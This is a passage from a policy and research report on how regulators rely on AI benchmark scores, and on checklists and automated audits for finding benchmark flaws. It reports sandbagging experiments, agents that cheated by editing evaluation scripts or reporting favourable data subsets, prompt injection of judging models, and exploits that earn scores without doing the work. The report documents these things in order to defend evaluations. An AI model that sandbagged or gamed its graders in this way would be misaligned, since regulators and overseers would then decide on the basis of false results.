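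The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to a summary by the law firm WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand information, get access to models for evaluation and require changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In most cases, the EU AI Office will rely on scores that developers produced, because it doesn't routinely test models itself. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can evaluate a model directly if a developer's information is insufficient or if the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The European Commission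 says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The strongest public pressure so far followed incidents, not scores. On September 11, a journalist asked about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, some of which had broken into Hugging Face in July. A Commission spokesman replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews ran the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

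### The classified American threshold

In the US, a secret test now helps decide how the government treats a new model. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies until August 1 to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model".

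The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president couldn't have created one anyway without authority from Congress.

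The agencies needed a new test. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents from the security firm Armadin had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin's co-founder called those benchmarks "totally saturated".

The White House said it had met the August deadline for its framework for testing AI models but wouldn't disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner wrote that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

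*Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball guessed in June that officials were using secrecy to hide their failure to agree on anything better than a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. A more ordinary reason to classify a test of hacking skills is that its tasks could help attackers or end up in training data.

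Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July.

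The Center for American Progress, a think tank, opposes much of what the administration does, and the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, so that case may not be typical. But OpenAI itself said it had limited the launch at the government's request. The export controls also came seven weeks before the benchmarking process was due, so the government evidently doesn't need a score from that process to restrict a model.

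If the threshold determines which developers come under this kind of pressure, mistakes in the test matter much as mistakes in a law would. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the public cannot check whether the tasks can be solved or the grader works.

### Voluntary tests, state law and proposals

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reports that the department renegotiated its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

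The same article describes AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme from the standards agency NIST. Organisations submit an unpublished dataset and a suitable task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on data that shouldn't be in their training sets. The first evaluations, planned for August 2026, cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

AITE is a good defence against contamination, which undermined SWE-bench Verified. But a benchmark with unseen data can still have wrong answers or an unfair grader, and outsiders will find these errors harder to spot if they never see the data. The programme is voluntary, like NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, and its first tasks don't involve agents.

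California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, defines frontier models by a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish how they set and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Like the EU's code, the act requires a company to disclose and follow a testing policy but sets no maximum score.

Congress has not passed a law that goes further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

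An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a mandatory evaluation programme in the Energy Department, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). If Congress enacts one of these bills, someone will have to decide how much weight to give a test result when deciding whether to block a model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models with their developers' cooperation but has no legal power to demand access or stop a release. Its influence comes from its technical work and what it publishes, such as its findings on cheating in cybersecurity tests. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and a statutory test would need the same safeguard. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to matter under the UK's Online Safety Act too, because large platforms increasingly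 use AI to select and rank what people see.

### How an error crosses a threshold

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of the tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities. Model A can solve 65% of sound tasks, but 30% of the tasks in the test are impossible to pass. Its score is 0.65 × 0.70, or 45.5%, so it is exempt. Model B solves only 40%, but the grader wrongly passes a fifth of its failed attempts. Its score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 52%, so it has to comply even though it is less capable than Model A.

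These faults change what the 50% rule means. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to solve 71% of the rest to trigger the rule. If the grader passes a fifth of failed attempts, a model triggers it by solving 37.5% of the tasks.

A test with both faults would classify these two models correctly, but only by luck. If the grader passed a fifth of failures on the possible tasks, A would score 50.4% and B 36.4%. A third model that could solve 60% of sound tasks would score 47.6% and wrongly escape regulation.

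Even a faultless test can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold by chance. If a rule applies to models that score at least 50%, a model with a 55% chance of success on each of 100 independent tasks will score below the threshold about 13% of the time. A regulator could reduce such misses by applying the rule unless the whole margin of error is below 50%, but the rule would then apply to more harmless models.

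If the rule misses model A, the developer saves money and the public bears the risk. A hospital hit by a cyberattack, for example, had no say in how the benchmark was graded. If the rule wrongly covers model B, its developer pays for unnecessary safeguards and its customers may wait longer. The regulator also loses time it could have spent on a more dangerous model, which is a serious loss for a unit of 36 people.

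A lenient grader burdens the developer under a danger threshold, but it helps the developer when a high score counts in the product's favour. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to help show that high-risk AI systems meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness, though the EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027. If an accuracy rule required a system to get at least half of its cases right, Model B would pass with its inflated 52%, and the people it served would be harmed by a system that gets 60% of cases wrong.

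### Two warnings to policymakers

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the JRC, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the weaknesses of AI benchmarks. They began with well-known critical papers, then followed the references in those papers and the later work that cited them. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial pressure, gaming, saturation and risks nobody has thought to test for.

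One of the review's examples is an image model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The review also cites a study by Reuel and colleagues, which found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating their results.

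Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is a particular problem for regulators because a company that wants high scores when advertising a product may want low ones when facing a danger threshold. In experiments described in the review, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) prompted models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. The models did so while keeping their scores on harmless tests. This shows that a developer could hide a capability, but it doesn't show that any developer has done so.

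Ren and colleagues, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

The review can't show how common these faults are, because its core papers were chosen for criticising benchmarks. It also leaves out most papers that introduce new benchmarks and doesn't assess the remedies that researchers have proposed. It concludes that benchmarks can't yet provide the assurances policymakers want, either alone or as the main evidence, and that regulators need a standard way to judge which ones to trust. Popularity isn't a sufficient reason to trust a benchmark, since researchers often cite one because everyone else does. Three of the review's authors are also listed on the JRC's later proposal for a benchmark threshold, which suggests they don't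 consider the problems hopeless.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, tells policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. A claim about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, needs much less evidence than a claim about an abstract quality such as intelligence. Getting sums right is enough to show that a model can be used as a calculator, but not that it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning.

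The guide's questions also apply to the law. The EU's "high impact capabilities" are an abstract quality, which the JRC proposal would measure partly with GPQA-Diamond. The scores might still separate the most advanced models from the rest, which is what the classification needs. But they would be much weaker evidence that a particular model could cause a particular kind of harm, and anyone asking the guide's third question would notice if they were used that way.

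The guide is less helpful for detecting faulty graders. A policymaker could confirm that a company claimed its model could repair software and tested it on that task, and still not know that a third of the tests reject correct repairs.

### What regulators could use instead

Computing power is the main alternative to benchmark scores already in law. A developer can estimate it before training starts and without a grader, and a model can't lower it by underperforming. But it doesn't measure what the model can do. Eriksson and colleagues point out that improvements made after training can add capabilities with less computing power. A computing threshold also doesn't account for the scaffold, which made a tenfold difference to GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite. Computing power works better for choosing which models to examine than for measuring how dangerous they are.

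Experts can weigh evidence that no formula covers, such as a low score on a test known to be broken. The AI Act allows for this through the scientific panel's alerts and the Commission's own power to classify a model. In the US, the director of the National Security Agency has similar discretion. But outsiders may be unable to tell a sound judgement from a political one, especially if the reasons are secret. Conner worries that an administration could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's.

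A regulator could also ask the developer for a safety case. This is more flexible than a pass mark because the developer has to explain why its tests are relevant and what they might have missed. But the evidence usually includes test scores, and an unsound test can mislead a regulator as easily in a safety case as on its own. The flaw may also be harder to notice within a long argument.

Incident reports describe what a model did, so they don't depend on a benchmark's tasks resembling reality. They have also prompted the EU's clearest threats so far. But a report comes after the event, and a new model has no record, so reports are more useful for correcting a decision than for making the first one. The number of reports also depends on how closely a developer looks for incidents, so a careless company may appear safer than a vigilant one.

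### Is a flawed test better than none?

One defence of score thresholds, which holds under some conditions, is that regulators have to decide anyway and even a flawed test gives them some information. In a hypothetical case, 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags seven of them along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The regulator could restrict the flagged models, or ignore the test and treat all the models alike.

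| Policy | Dangerous models released without restrictions | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict none | 10 | 0 |
| Restrict those the test flags | 3 | 18 |
| Restrict all | 0 | 90 |

Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, and D the harm from restricting a harmless one. Using the test leads to a total harm of 3H + 18D, compared with 10H for restricting nothing and 90D for restricting everything. The flawed test is therefore better than either alternative if H is between about 2.6 and 24 times D. If H is a hundred times D, restricting everything does less harm, so a low score from this test shouldn't exempt any model from restrictions.

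The calculation assumes that the regulator knows how often the test is wrong. If not, a low score may do harm by leading officials to drop a precaution they would otherwise have taken. A safer approach is to look more closely at models that score high and to require other evidence before treating a low score as reassurance. The AI Act partly does this, since a model trained with enough computing power falls under the presumption even if it scores badly.

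The defence is also stronger for a public test than for a secret one. Many of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were public, which let outsiders estimate how much of the benchmark was broken but also let models copy the answers. Copying is less of a problem with a classified test, but few people can look for its faults. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which responds to the executive order, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A government that keeps its current tasks secret could partly answer that objection by publishing retired tasks and the mistakes it found in them.

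## The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, item by item

Eriksson and colleagues concluded that regulators need a standard way to judge which benchmarks to trust. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) is one candidate for tests of agents. It has 43 items: 10 about the tasks, 20 about the grading and 13 about how the builders report their results. Builders can use it to look for faults before release, and anyone relying on a score can use it to find out what the builders checked.

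Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois wrote the ABC with 23 co-authors, including researchers from Stanford, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute. They released it in July 2025, and a later version of the paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The project also publishes the items as a scoring form, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*.

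### Where the items came from

To find the benchmarks that AI developers were using, Zhu and colleagues went through launch posts and technical reports from eight companies between January 2024 and March 2025. They added benchmarks that had won academic awards, for a total of 78, then narrowed these to 17 agentic benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and GAIA (a set of questions for general-purpose assistants).

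The items draw on good practice in those 17 benchmarks, published reports of errors, research on software testing, and the team's experience of building benchmarks. For example, the rule that agents must not be able to reach the answers is based on good practice in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and on a flaw in SWE-Lancer that let agents overwrite the tests. τ-bench led to two items, one based on its practice of resetting its database before each run and the other on a flaw that let an agent pass tasks by doing nothing.

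A list made this way is better at catching known faults than new ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be incomplete and that future agents may create problems it doesn't cover.

### Ten checks on the tasks

The task items guard against shortcuts, which cause false passes, and impossible tasks, which cause false fails.

The items on tools mostly prevent false fails. Builders should state which software versions the agent will use (T.1), make sure outside services stay available and the agent won't exceed their request limits (T.2), and stop the run if a service goes down (T.3). Otherwise an agent may write correct code for the wrong version of a library, or get a zero because a website was offline. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, lost a point because its instructions didn't give the Python and PyTorch versions.

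The items on the environment require builders to clear everything left by earlier runs (T.4), isolate the agent from the answers (T.5) and freeze the environment at release (T.6). Leftovers can raise or lower a score. BIRD did not reset its database files between runs or make them read-only, so a query that deleted records could change the results of later questions. Isolation prevents the false passes that were possible in SWE-Lancer, and freezing prevents the false fails that website changes caused in OSWorld.

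The remaining items concern the implementation. Builders should verify the reference answers (T.7), confirm that every task is solvable (T.8), provide an oracle solver (T.9) and look for exploitable bugs (T.10).

An *oracle solver* is a program that has the solution to each task and carries it out. Running it through the harness shows that the environment works and that the grader accepts at least one correct solution. In SWE-bench, the developers' patch serves this purpose.

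Because the oracle has the answer, it can't show whether the instructions give an agent enough information or whether the grader accepts other correct solutions. The pyreverse task in SWE-bench Verified would pass this check even though its instructions don't state the function name.

Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting outliers in pilot runs to find bugs. If agents consistently fail an easy task, the task may be impossible. If they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may contain shortcuts. An outlier is only a reason to read the transcripts, because agents sometimes find tasks easy that people find hard.

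### Twenty checks on the grading

The grading items that apply to a benchmark depend on its type of grader, so no benchmark has to meet all 20. Ten apply to WebArena, which uses several graders, and only one applies to MLE-bench.

| Type of grader | What builders should do | Errors this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching, whole or partial | Accept equivalent wording and harmless extra words (O.a.1–2) | False fails |
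| Partial-text matching | Handle words such as "not", reject lists of every possible answer, and avoid guessable answers (O.b.1–3) | False passes |
| Judging model | Measure its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and make it resist manipulation (O.c.1–2) | Both |
| Unit or end-to-end tests | Verify the tests and measure their quality (O.d.1–2) | Both |
| Fuzz testing | Cover edge cases, vary every relevant property of the input, and use inputs that affect the output (O.e.1–3) | False passes |
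| End-to-end tests | Exercise all relevant parts of the code and prevent flaky results (O.f.1–2) | False passes and random errors |
| State comparison | Accept every valid final state, check for unwanted changes, and make the correct state hard to reach by accident (O.g.1–3) | Both |
| Answer matching after multistep reasoning | State the answer format and make lucky guesses unlikely (O.h.1–2) | Both |
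| Quality score | Choose a measure that agents can't raise without doing the task (O.i.1) | False passes |

*Flaky* tests can pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed. The checklist suggests measuring the quality of tests with coverage and *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a program. A program with more paths generally needs more tests. This item applied to three of the assessed benchmarks, and none of them had used such a measure.

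The item on answer formats covers unstated assumptions in the grading software. One grader for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, was written for answers that begin with "Answer:", so it could miss an agent's correct answer in another format.

A quality score is for tasks that have no perfect answer, such as building the most accurate prediction model. MLE-bench compares the agent's result with human entries in the original competition. Zhu and colleagues judged that measure hard to exploit.

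### Thirteen checks on reporting

Almost any benchmark will still have some faults, especially when tests or a judging model are used for grading. The reporting items are meant to help readers allow for those faults.

Builders should publish at least some of the tasks (R.1) and the harness (R.2), so that outsiders can look for faults. A private test set (R.3) and regular updates (R.4) protect against contamination. Builders should also explain how the results relate to the ability they want to test (R.5). They should state whether they are evaluating a model or a whole agent (R.6), because readers may otherwise credit the model for results that depend on its scaffold.

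Builders should report what they did about known flaws (R.7), how the remaining flaws could affect scores (R.8), and how large that effect is (R.9). They should also report statistical uncertainty (R.10) and tell readers how to interpret flawed results (R.11), so that readers don't put too much confidence in small differences.

The last two items require a comparison with people or another non-AI baseline (R.12) and with a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing (R.13). These comparisons show whether a score is impressive or an agent could get it without any skill. Running an idle agent takes very little effort and would have exposed the problem in τ-bench's airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and credited only GAIA with a trivial baseline, a search engine.

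To show what complete reporting looks like, Zhu and colleagues wrote an example for BIRD. Using an outside review of 500 tasks, they estimated that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. They then adjusted every leaderboard score and calculated a range of possible ranks. The leading system had scored 74.9%, but its adjusted interval ran from 66.8% to 71.4%, and its true rank could have been from first to 13th.

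The wide range of ranks is a useful warning, but the adjustment may go in the wrong direction. It assumes that passes and fails are equally likely to have wrong references. A correct query will usually fail against a wrong reference, so wrong references should be more common among the fails. With 11.65% as both the false-pass and false-fail rates, the misgrading formula gives the leader a true success rate of 82.5%, well above its measured score. A benchmark can therefore satisfy the items on measuring flaws and uncertainty with a calculation that misleads its readers.

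### How ten benchmarks scored

A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies and zero otherwise. Its score for each part is the percentage of applicable items it satisfies, and its overall score is the average of the three part scores. The website for *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, gives the results for ten benchmarks. The last column below pools the verdicts from all three parts, weighting every applicable item equally.

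| Benchmark | Tasks | Grading | Reporting | Overall | All items pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 90 | 100 | 92 | 94.1 | 91.7 |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69 | 89.7 | 84.0 |
| GAIA | 60 | 100 | 54 | 71.3 | 60.0 |
| τ-bench | 100 | 50 | 46 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| OSWorld | 80 | 67 | 46 | 64.3 | 61.5 |
| SWE-Lancer | 80 | 50 | 54 | 61.3 | 63.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 50 | 31 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
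| BIRD | 60 | 50 | 46 | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| WebArena | 40 | 50 | 46 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| KernelBench | 80 | 0 | 54 | 44.6 | 57.7 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and all had gaps in their reporting. Nine gave no measure of statistical uncertainty, and only MLE-bench had a plan to update its tasks regularly.

### The repair of CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. Its grader checks whether the agent has achieved one of several listed attack goals. Zhu and colleagues applied the ABC to the benchmark and found two faults that let failed attacks pass.

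One type of attack makes a database pause when a guess about its contents is right, so the attacker learns from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. But the command could appear there without running, so an agent could pass by including it somewhere in a query. This flaw had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

In another type of attack, the agent has to trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server. The agent was on the same network, so it could contact the server directly without attacking the application. The team became suspicious when agents consistently passed in trial runs. After the team blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10 points.

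The paper credits the first discovery to the item on accepting every valid final state (O.g.1), but that item mainly prevents false fails, and the fault seems closer to O.g.3, which covers states that are too easy to produce. The paper credits the second discovery to the oracle solver (T.9), but the team made it by noticing an outlier in trial runs, the method the paper recommends under T.10. The checklist may have helped mainly by making people look closely at the grader, whichever item they had in mind.

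Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. The paper's abstract gives it as 33%, which appears to be the first fault's 32.5 points rounded up. The case shows that people using the checklist can find large errors, but not that they find more than they would in an ordinary review. Zhu was also the first author of the CVE-Bench paper, so the team knew the code unusually well.

### Weights and judgement

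All faults count equally in the scoring, however serious they are. SWE-Lancer allowed an agent to score 100% without doing any work, and lost two of its ten task points, for a score of 80. MLE-bench lost one point for not naming some software versions, and scored 90.

An item's weight also depends on how many other items apply. MLE-bench's single grading item accounts for a third of its overall score, while each of WebArena's ten accounts for a thirtieth. The averaging rule affects the ranking of benchmarks, much as it affects the ranking of agents. If all applicable items counted equally, GAIA would fall from third place to joint sixth and KernelBench would rise from last to eighth.

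Many of the verdicts are also debatable. WebArena lost the point for being free of exploitable bugs because an agent that does nothing could pass some of its tasks. τ-bench kept that point, although such an agent could pass many of its airline tasks. The paper even uses τ-bench as an example of a failure of task validity, but gives it full marks for its tasks and deducts points for the flaw only under grading.

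SWE-bench Verified got credit for verifying its tests, although the assessors noted that its paper "does not mention any verification process". Cybench got three reporting points because the assessors found no flaws that its builders needed to discuss. Andy Zhang, who co-wrote the ABC, was also first author of the Cybench paper, which is a reason to want an independent assessment. Zhu and colleagues publish a reason for every verdict, so outsiders can spot such inconsistencies, but they don't estimate how often two assessors would agree.

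Some items are also too broad for anyone to answer from a benchmark's documentation. SWE-bench Verified got full marks for its tasks partly because each came from a real issue that developers had resolved. Seven months later, OpenAI's audit found dozens of them badly flawed. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect the tasks one by one. When they removed those with issues, average performance on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9%. Someone has to check all 500 tasks to confirm that they are solvable, and readers can't tell from a single tick whether anyone has.

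A good score can also go out of date. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends a new audit whenever the task environment, grader, harness or scoring rule changes. The ten assessments describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and several of those benchmarks have changed since.

### What the checklist leaves out

A benchmark could satisfy every applicable item with 50 nearly identical tasks. The ABC requires builders to explain how their tasks relate to the ability they want to test, but not to show that the tasks are a representative sample of it. All ten benchmarks passed this item, whereas barely half of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence of construct validity. The two reviews covered different benchmarks, but the ABC's standard is also easier to meet because a clear explanation is enough.

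Bean and colleagues' own eight recommendations put more weight on this problem. They tell builders to:

- define the ability they want to measure
- measure that ability and nothing else
- choose representative tasks
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse errors
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability

The ABC covers contamination and statistics directly, and its inspection of outliers is a limited form of error analysis. It has no item on representative tasks or on the risks of reusing old datasets. The eight recommendations don't cover practical details such as whether an agent can overwrite the tests. A builder who follows only one list could miss faults that are covered by the other.

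BetterBench, which Anka Reuel, Amelia Hardy and colleagues published in 2024, was an earlier and broader attempt. It set out 46 good practices for benchmarks, from design to retirement, and applied them to 24 benchmarks, most of which didn't report statistical significance. The ABC's item on statistical uncertainty draws partly on this work.

Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier frameworks mainly concerned multiple-choice and text-generation tests, which don't involve tools or changing environments. The ABC's main addition is detailed advice on graders and environments. BetterBench is still useful because it covers maintenance, and a benchmark can meet most of the ABC's items at release and then go years without repairs.

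### Who uses it

Outsiders can submit assessments through the project's website, but its table lists only ten, all from the ABC team. Papers that introduce new benchmarks provide more evidence of adoption. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a test of scientific visualisation, organises its validity study around the ABC's two conditions. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which covers investment banking, reports that it meets all the relevant criteria, citing as evidence that an idle agent scores zero and that its automated grader agrees with human grades more consistently than a second person does.

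*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) includes a short self-assessment with its AGENT4SCI benchmark, in which agents try to improve published machine-learning models in fields such as astronomy and chemistry. The main gap in the self-assessment is the lack of a human baseline.

In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues gave agents the original research code and trusted the scores the agents reported. The agents cheated on five of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test data or by editing the evaluation script. The team then hid the test data, had a separate agent run the evaluation, and had a third agent audit the transcripts for cheating. The auditing agents caught every known case from the pilot and flagged none in the full benchmark.

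This supports the ABC's advice to keep agents away from the answers, but it doesn't test the checklist. Zhong and colleagues made the changes because of their pilot, and they also repaired the research code and used a different set of tasks.

Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough assessment outside the original project in *MultiVerse*. They applied all 43 items to five similar benchmarks and their own, MultiVerse, in which agents carry out errands across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. MultiVerse met 28 of 33 applicable items, followed by GAIA2 with 26 of 33. Toolathlon came last with 14 of 31.

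Yang and colleagues had to decide what some items meant. They applied the text-matching items to any text that a grader checks, including text in files and tool commands, and marked a benchmark down if they found examples of errors. On four of these items, 20 of the 24 verdicts across the six benchmarks were fails. For the item on exploitable bugs, the team counted security holes but not ordinary weaknesses in grading. WebArena would probably have kept its point under that standard, despite the idle agent.

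They were still grading their own benchmark against its rivals, and it came first. But they also reported its failures. Some of its checks reject correct answers because of how the answers are worded, they don't plan regular updates, and they considered a human baseline too expensive.

### Do benchmarks built with it have fewer errors?

Human reviewers checked MultiVerse's judging models on 200 attempts, and their corrections changed the final result of eight (4%). Six of these were false passes and two were false fails, so the judges had raised the success rate from 42% to 44%. This 2-point error is small compared with the 31 points in KernelBench, but it excludes any mistakes in MultiVerse's other checks, which are written in code.

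A separate language-model review of a sample of cases estimated that those coded checks had wrongly rejected about 2.1% of attempts in an early evaluation. The team then corrected many of the checks, but some remained too strict, so MultiVerse still failed three text-matching items. The ABC gives each of those failures the same weight as one of KernelBench's fuzz-testing failures, although KernelBench's errors were far larger.

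Little of MultiVerse's low error rate can be credited to the checklist. About 300 people wrote the tasks and a separate team of about 60 checked them. The paper uses the ABC to assess the result rather than to explain how the team found its mistakes. Teams that fill in a checklist may also be more careful to begin with.

CVE-Bench therefore remains the only before-and-after case, and it comes from the team that wrote the ABC. Nobody seems to have run a proper trial, in which some of the teams building similar benchmarks would get the checklist and others would not. Auditors who didn't know which teams had used it would then count the errors.

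## Security checks and automated audits of benchmarks

The ABC mostly guards against honest mistakes, such as a missing software version or a test that rejects good work. A benchmark can do well on it and still have gaps that only a cheating agent would use. MLE-bench, for example, came first in the ABC team's assessment. Ten months later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, got a near-perfect score on it without doing any machine-learning work. The problem was not the scoring measure but the software around it, which didn't count a crash during scoring as a failure, and the reference answers, which the agent could reach.

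A flaw that affects every task can remain in a benchmark for years without changing a score if no agent looks for gaps. An agent that does look can use the flaw to score 100%. Trial runs with honest agents therefore reveal little about this risk. Wang, Li and colleagues want builders to ask of each piece of information the grader reads, "what if the agent controlled this?"

### Eight kinds of flaw

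The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes:

- *Isolation failure*: the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change how the grader works.
- *Answers shipped with the test*: the agent can reach the reference solution, either in its own files or online.
- *Code execution in the grader*: the grader runs text from the agent as program code.
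- *Prompt injection*: a judging model treats part of the agent's answer as instructions.
- *Weak text matching*: a wrong answer passes because it happens to contain the expected text.
- *Gaps in the grading logic*: the grader checks something easier than the task.
- *Trust in untrusted output*: the grader takes its verdict from a file or message that the agent could have written.
- *Excessive permissions*: the agent has powers the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights.

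Some of these are harmless alone. Open internet access, for example, matters little if nothing useful is online, but it is serious if the answers are on a public website.

### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang, Li and colleagues turned the eight classes into 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups.

| Group | Questions | What builders should do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Run the grader outside the agent's environment, keep the answers out of it, and confirm that the grading scripts are unaltered |
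| Input handling | 4 | Treat the agent's output as data, never as code, and check its format |
| Judging models | 5 | Separate the agent's text from the judge's instructions, and compare verdicts with fixed rules |
| Scoring | 5 | Avoid loose matching of short answers, handle number formats, and count crashed tasks |
| Grading logic | 3 | Check the content of every answer, and run an agent that does nothing |
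| Permissions | 5 | Give the agent only the access each task requires |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Read the scoring code as an attacker would, and attack the whole system before release |

Under the ABC, builders should report how a trivial agent scores. The Agent-Eval Checklist is stricter and counts a task as flawed if a do-nothing agent scores above zero on it. That rule would have flagged many of τ-bench's airline tasks.

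But none of the 30 questions covers whether a task is solvable, whether its instructions are complete, or how uncertain the score is. Almost all of them prevent false passes, so a builder who wants to avoid false fails still needs the ABC. Wang, Li and colleagues tested only an automated version of these checks, so their results don't show whether people would find the flaws by working through the questions.

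### Proving that a score can be had without the work

The automated version is BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent (Claude Code in the study) through a three-stage audit. It first maps how a run begins, where the grader gets its information, and where material from the agent reaches the grader. It then scans for the eight classes of flaw, recording each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. Ordinary code-scanning tools help with simple patterns but often miss logic errors.

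In the last stage, BenchJack has to earn the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The run must start from the benchmark's official entry point, use a plain agent, and rely only on what a model could see and do in a real test. This stage matters because it is easier to check whether the benchmark awarded the points than to agree on whether a flaw is serious.

Wang, Li and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. It got near-perfect scores on all but AgentBench, whose tasks are so varied that the exploit worked on only one group of them. They reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The main flaws in six of the ten benchmarks included isolation failures or trust in untrusted output.

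SWE-bench Verified shows how a careful review can miss a security flaw. Its tests run in a container that the agent's patch has already changed, and the grader accepts the results without checking them. OpenAI's reviewers were looking for unclear issue descriptions and unfair tests, so they had no reason to notice the flaw.

The unearned scores confirm the main flaws, but the researchers give no false-alarm rate for the rest of the 219.

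How exploitable a benchmark looks also depends on what the attacker knows. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 terminal tasks without showing them the graders' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which reads the code first, got credit for nearly all of those 89.

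### Repair by repeated attack

BenchJack can also help repair benchmarks. A second coding agent patches the flaws, BenchJack attacks the patched benchmark, and the two repeat these steps until the attacks fail or the remaining flaws require a redesign.

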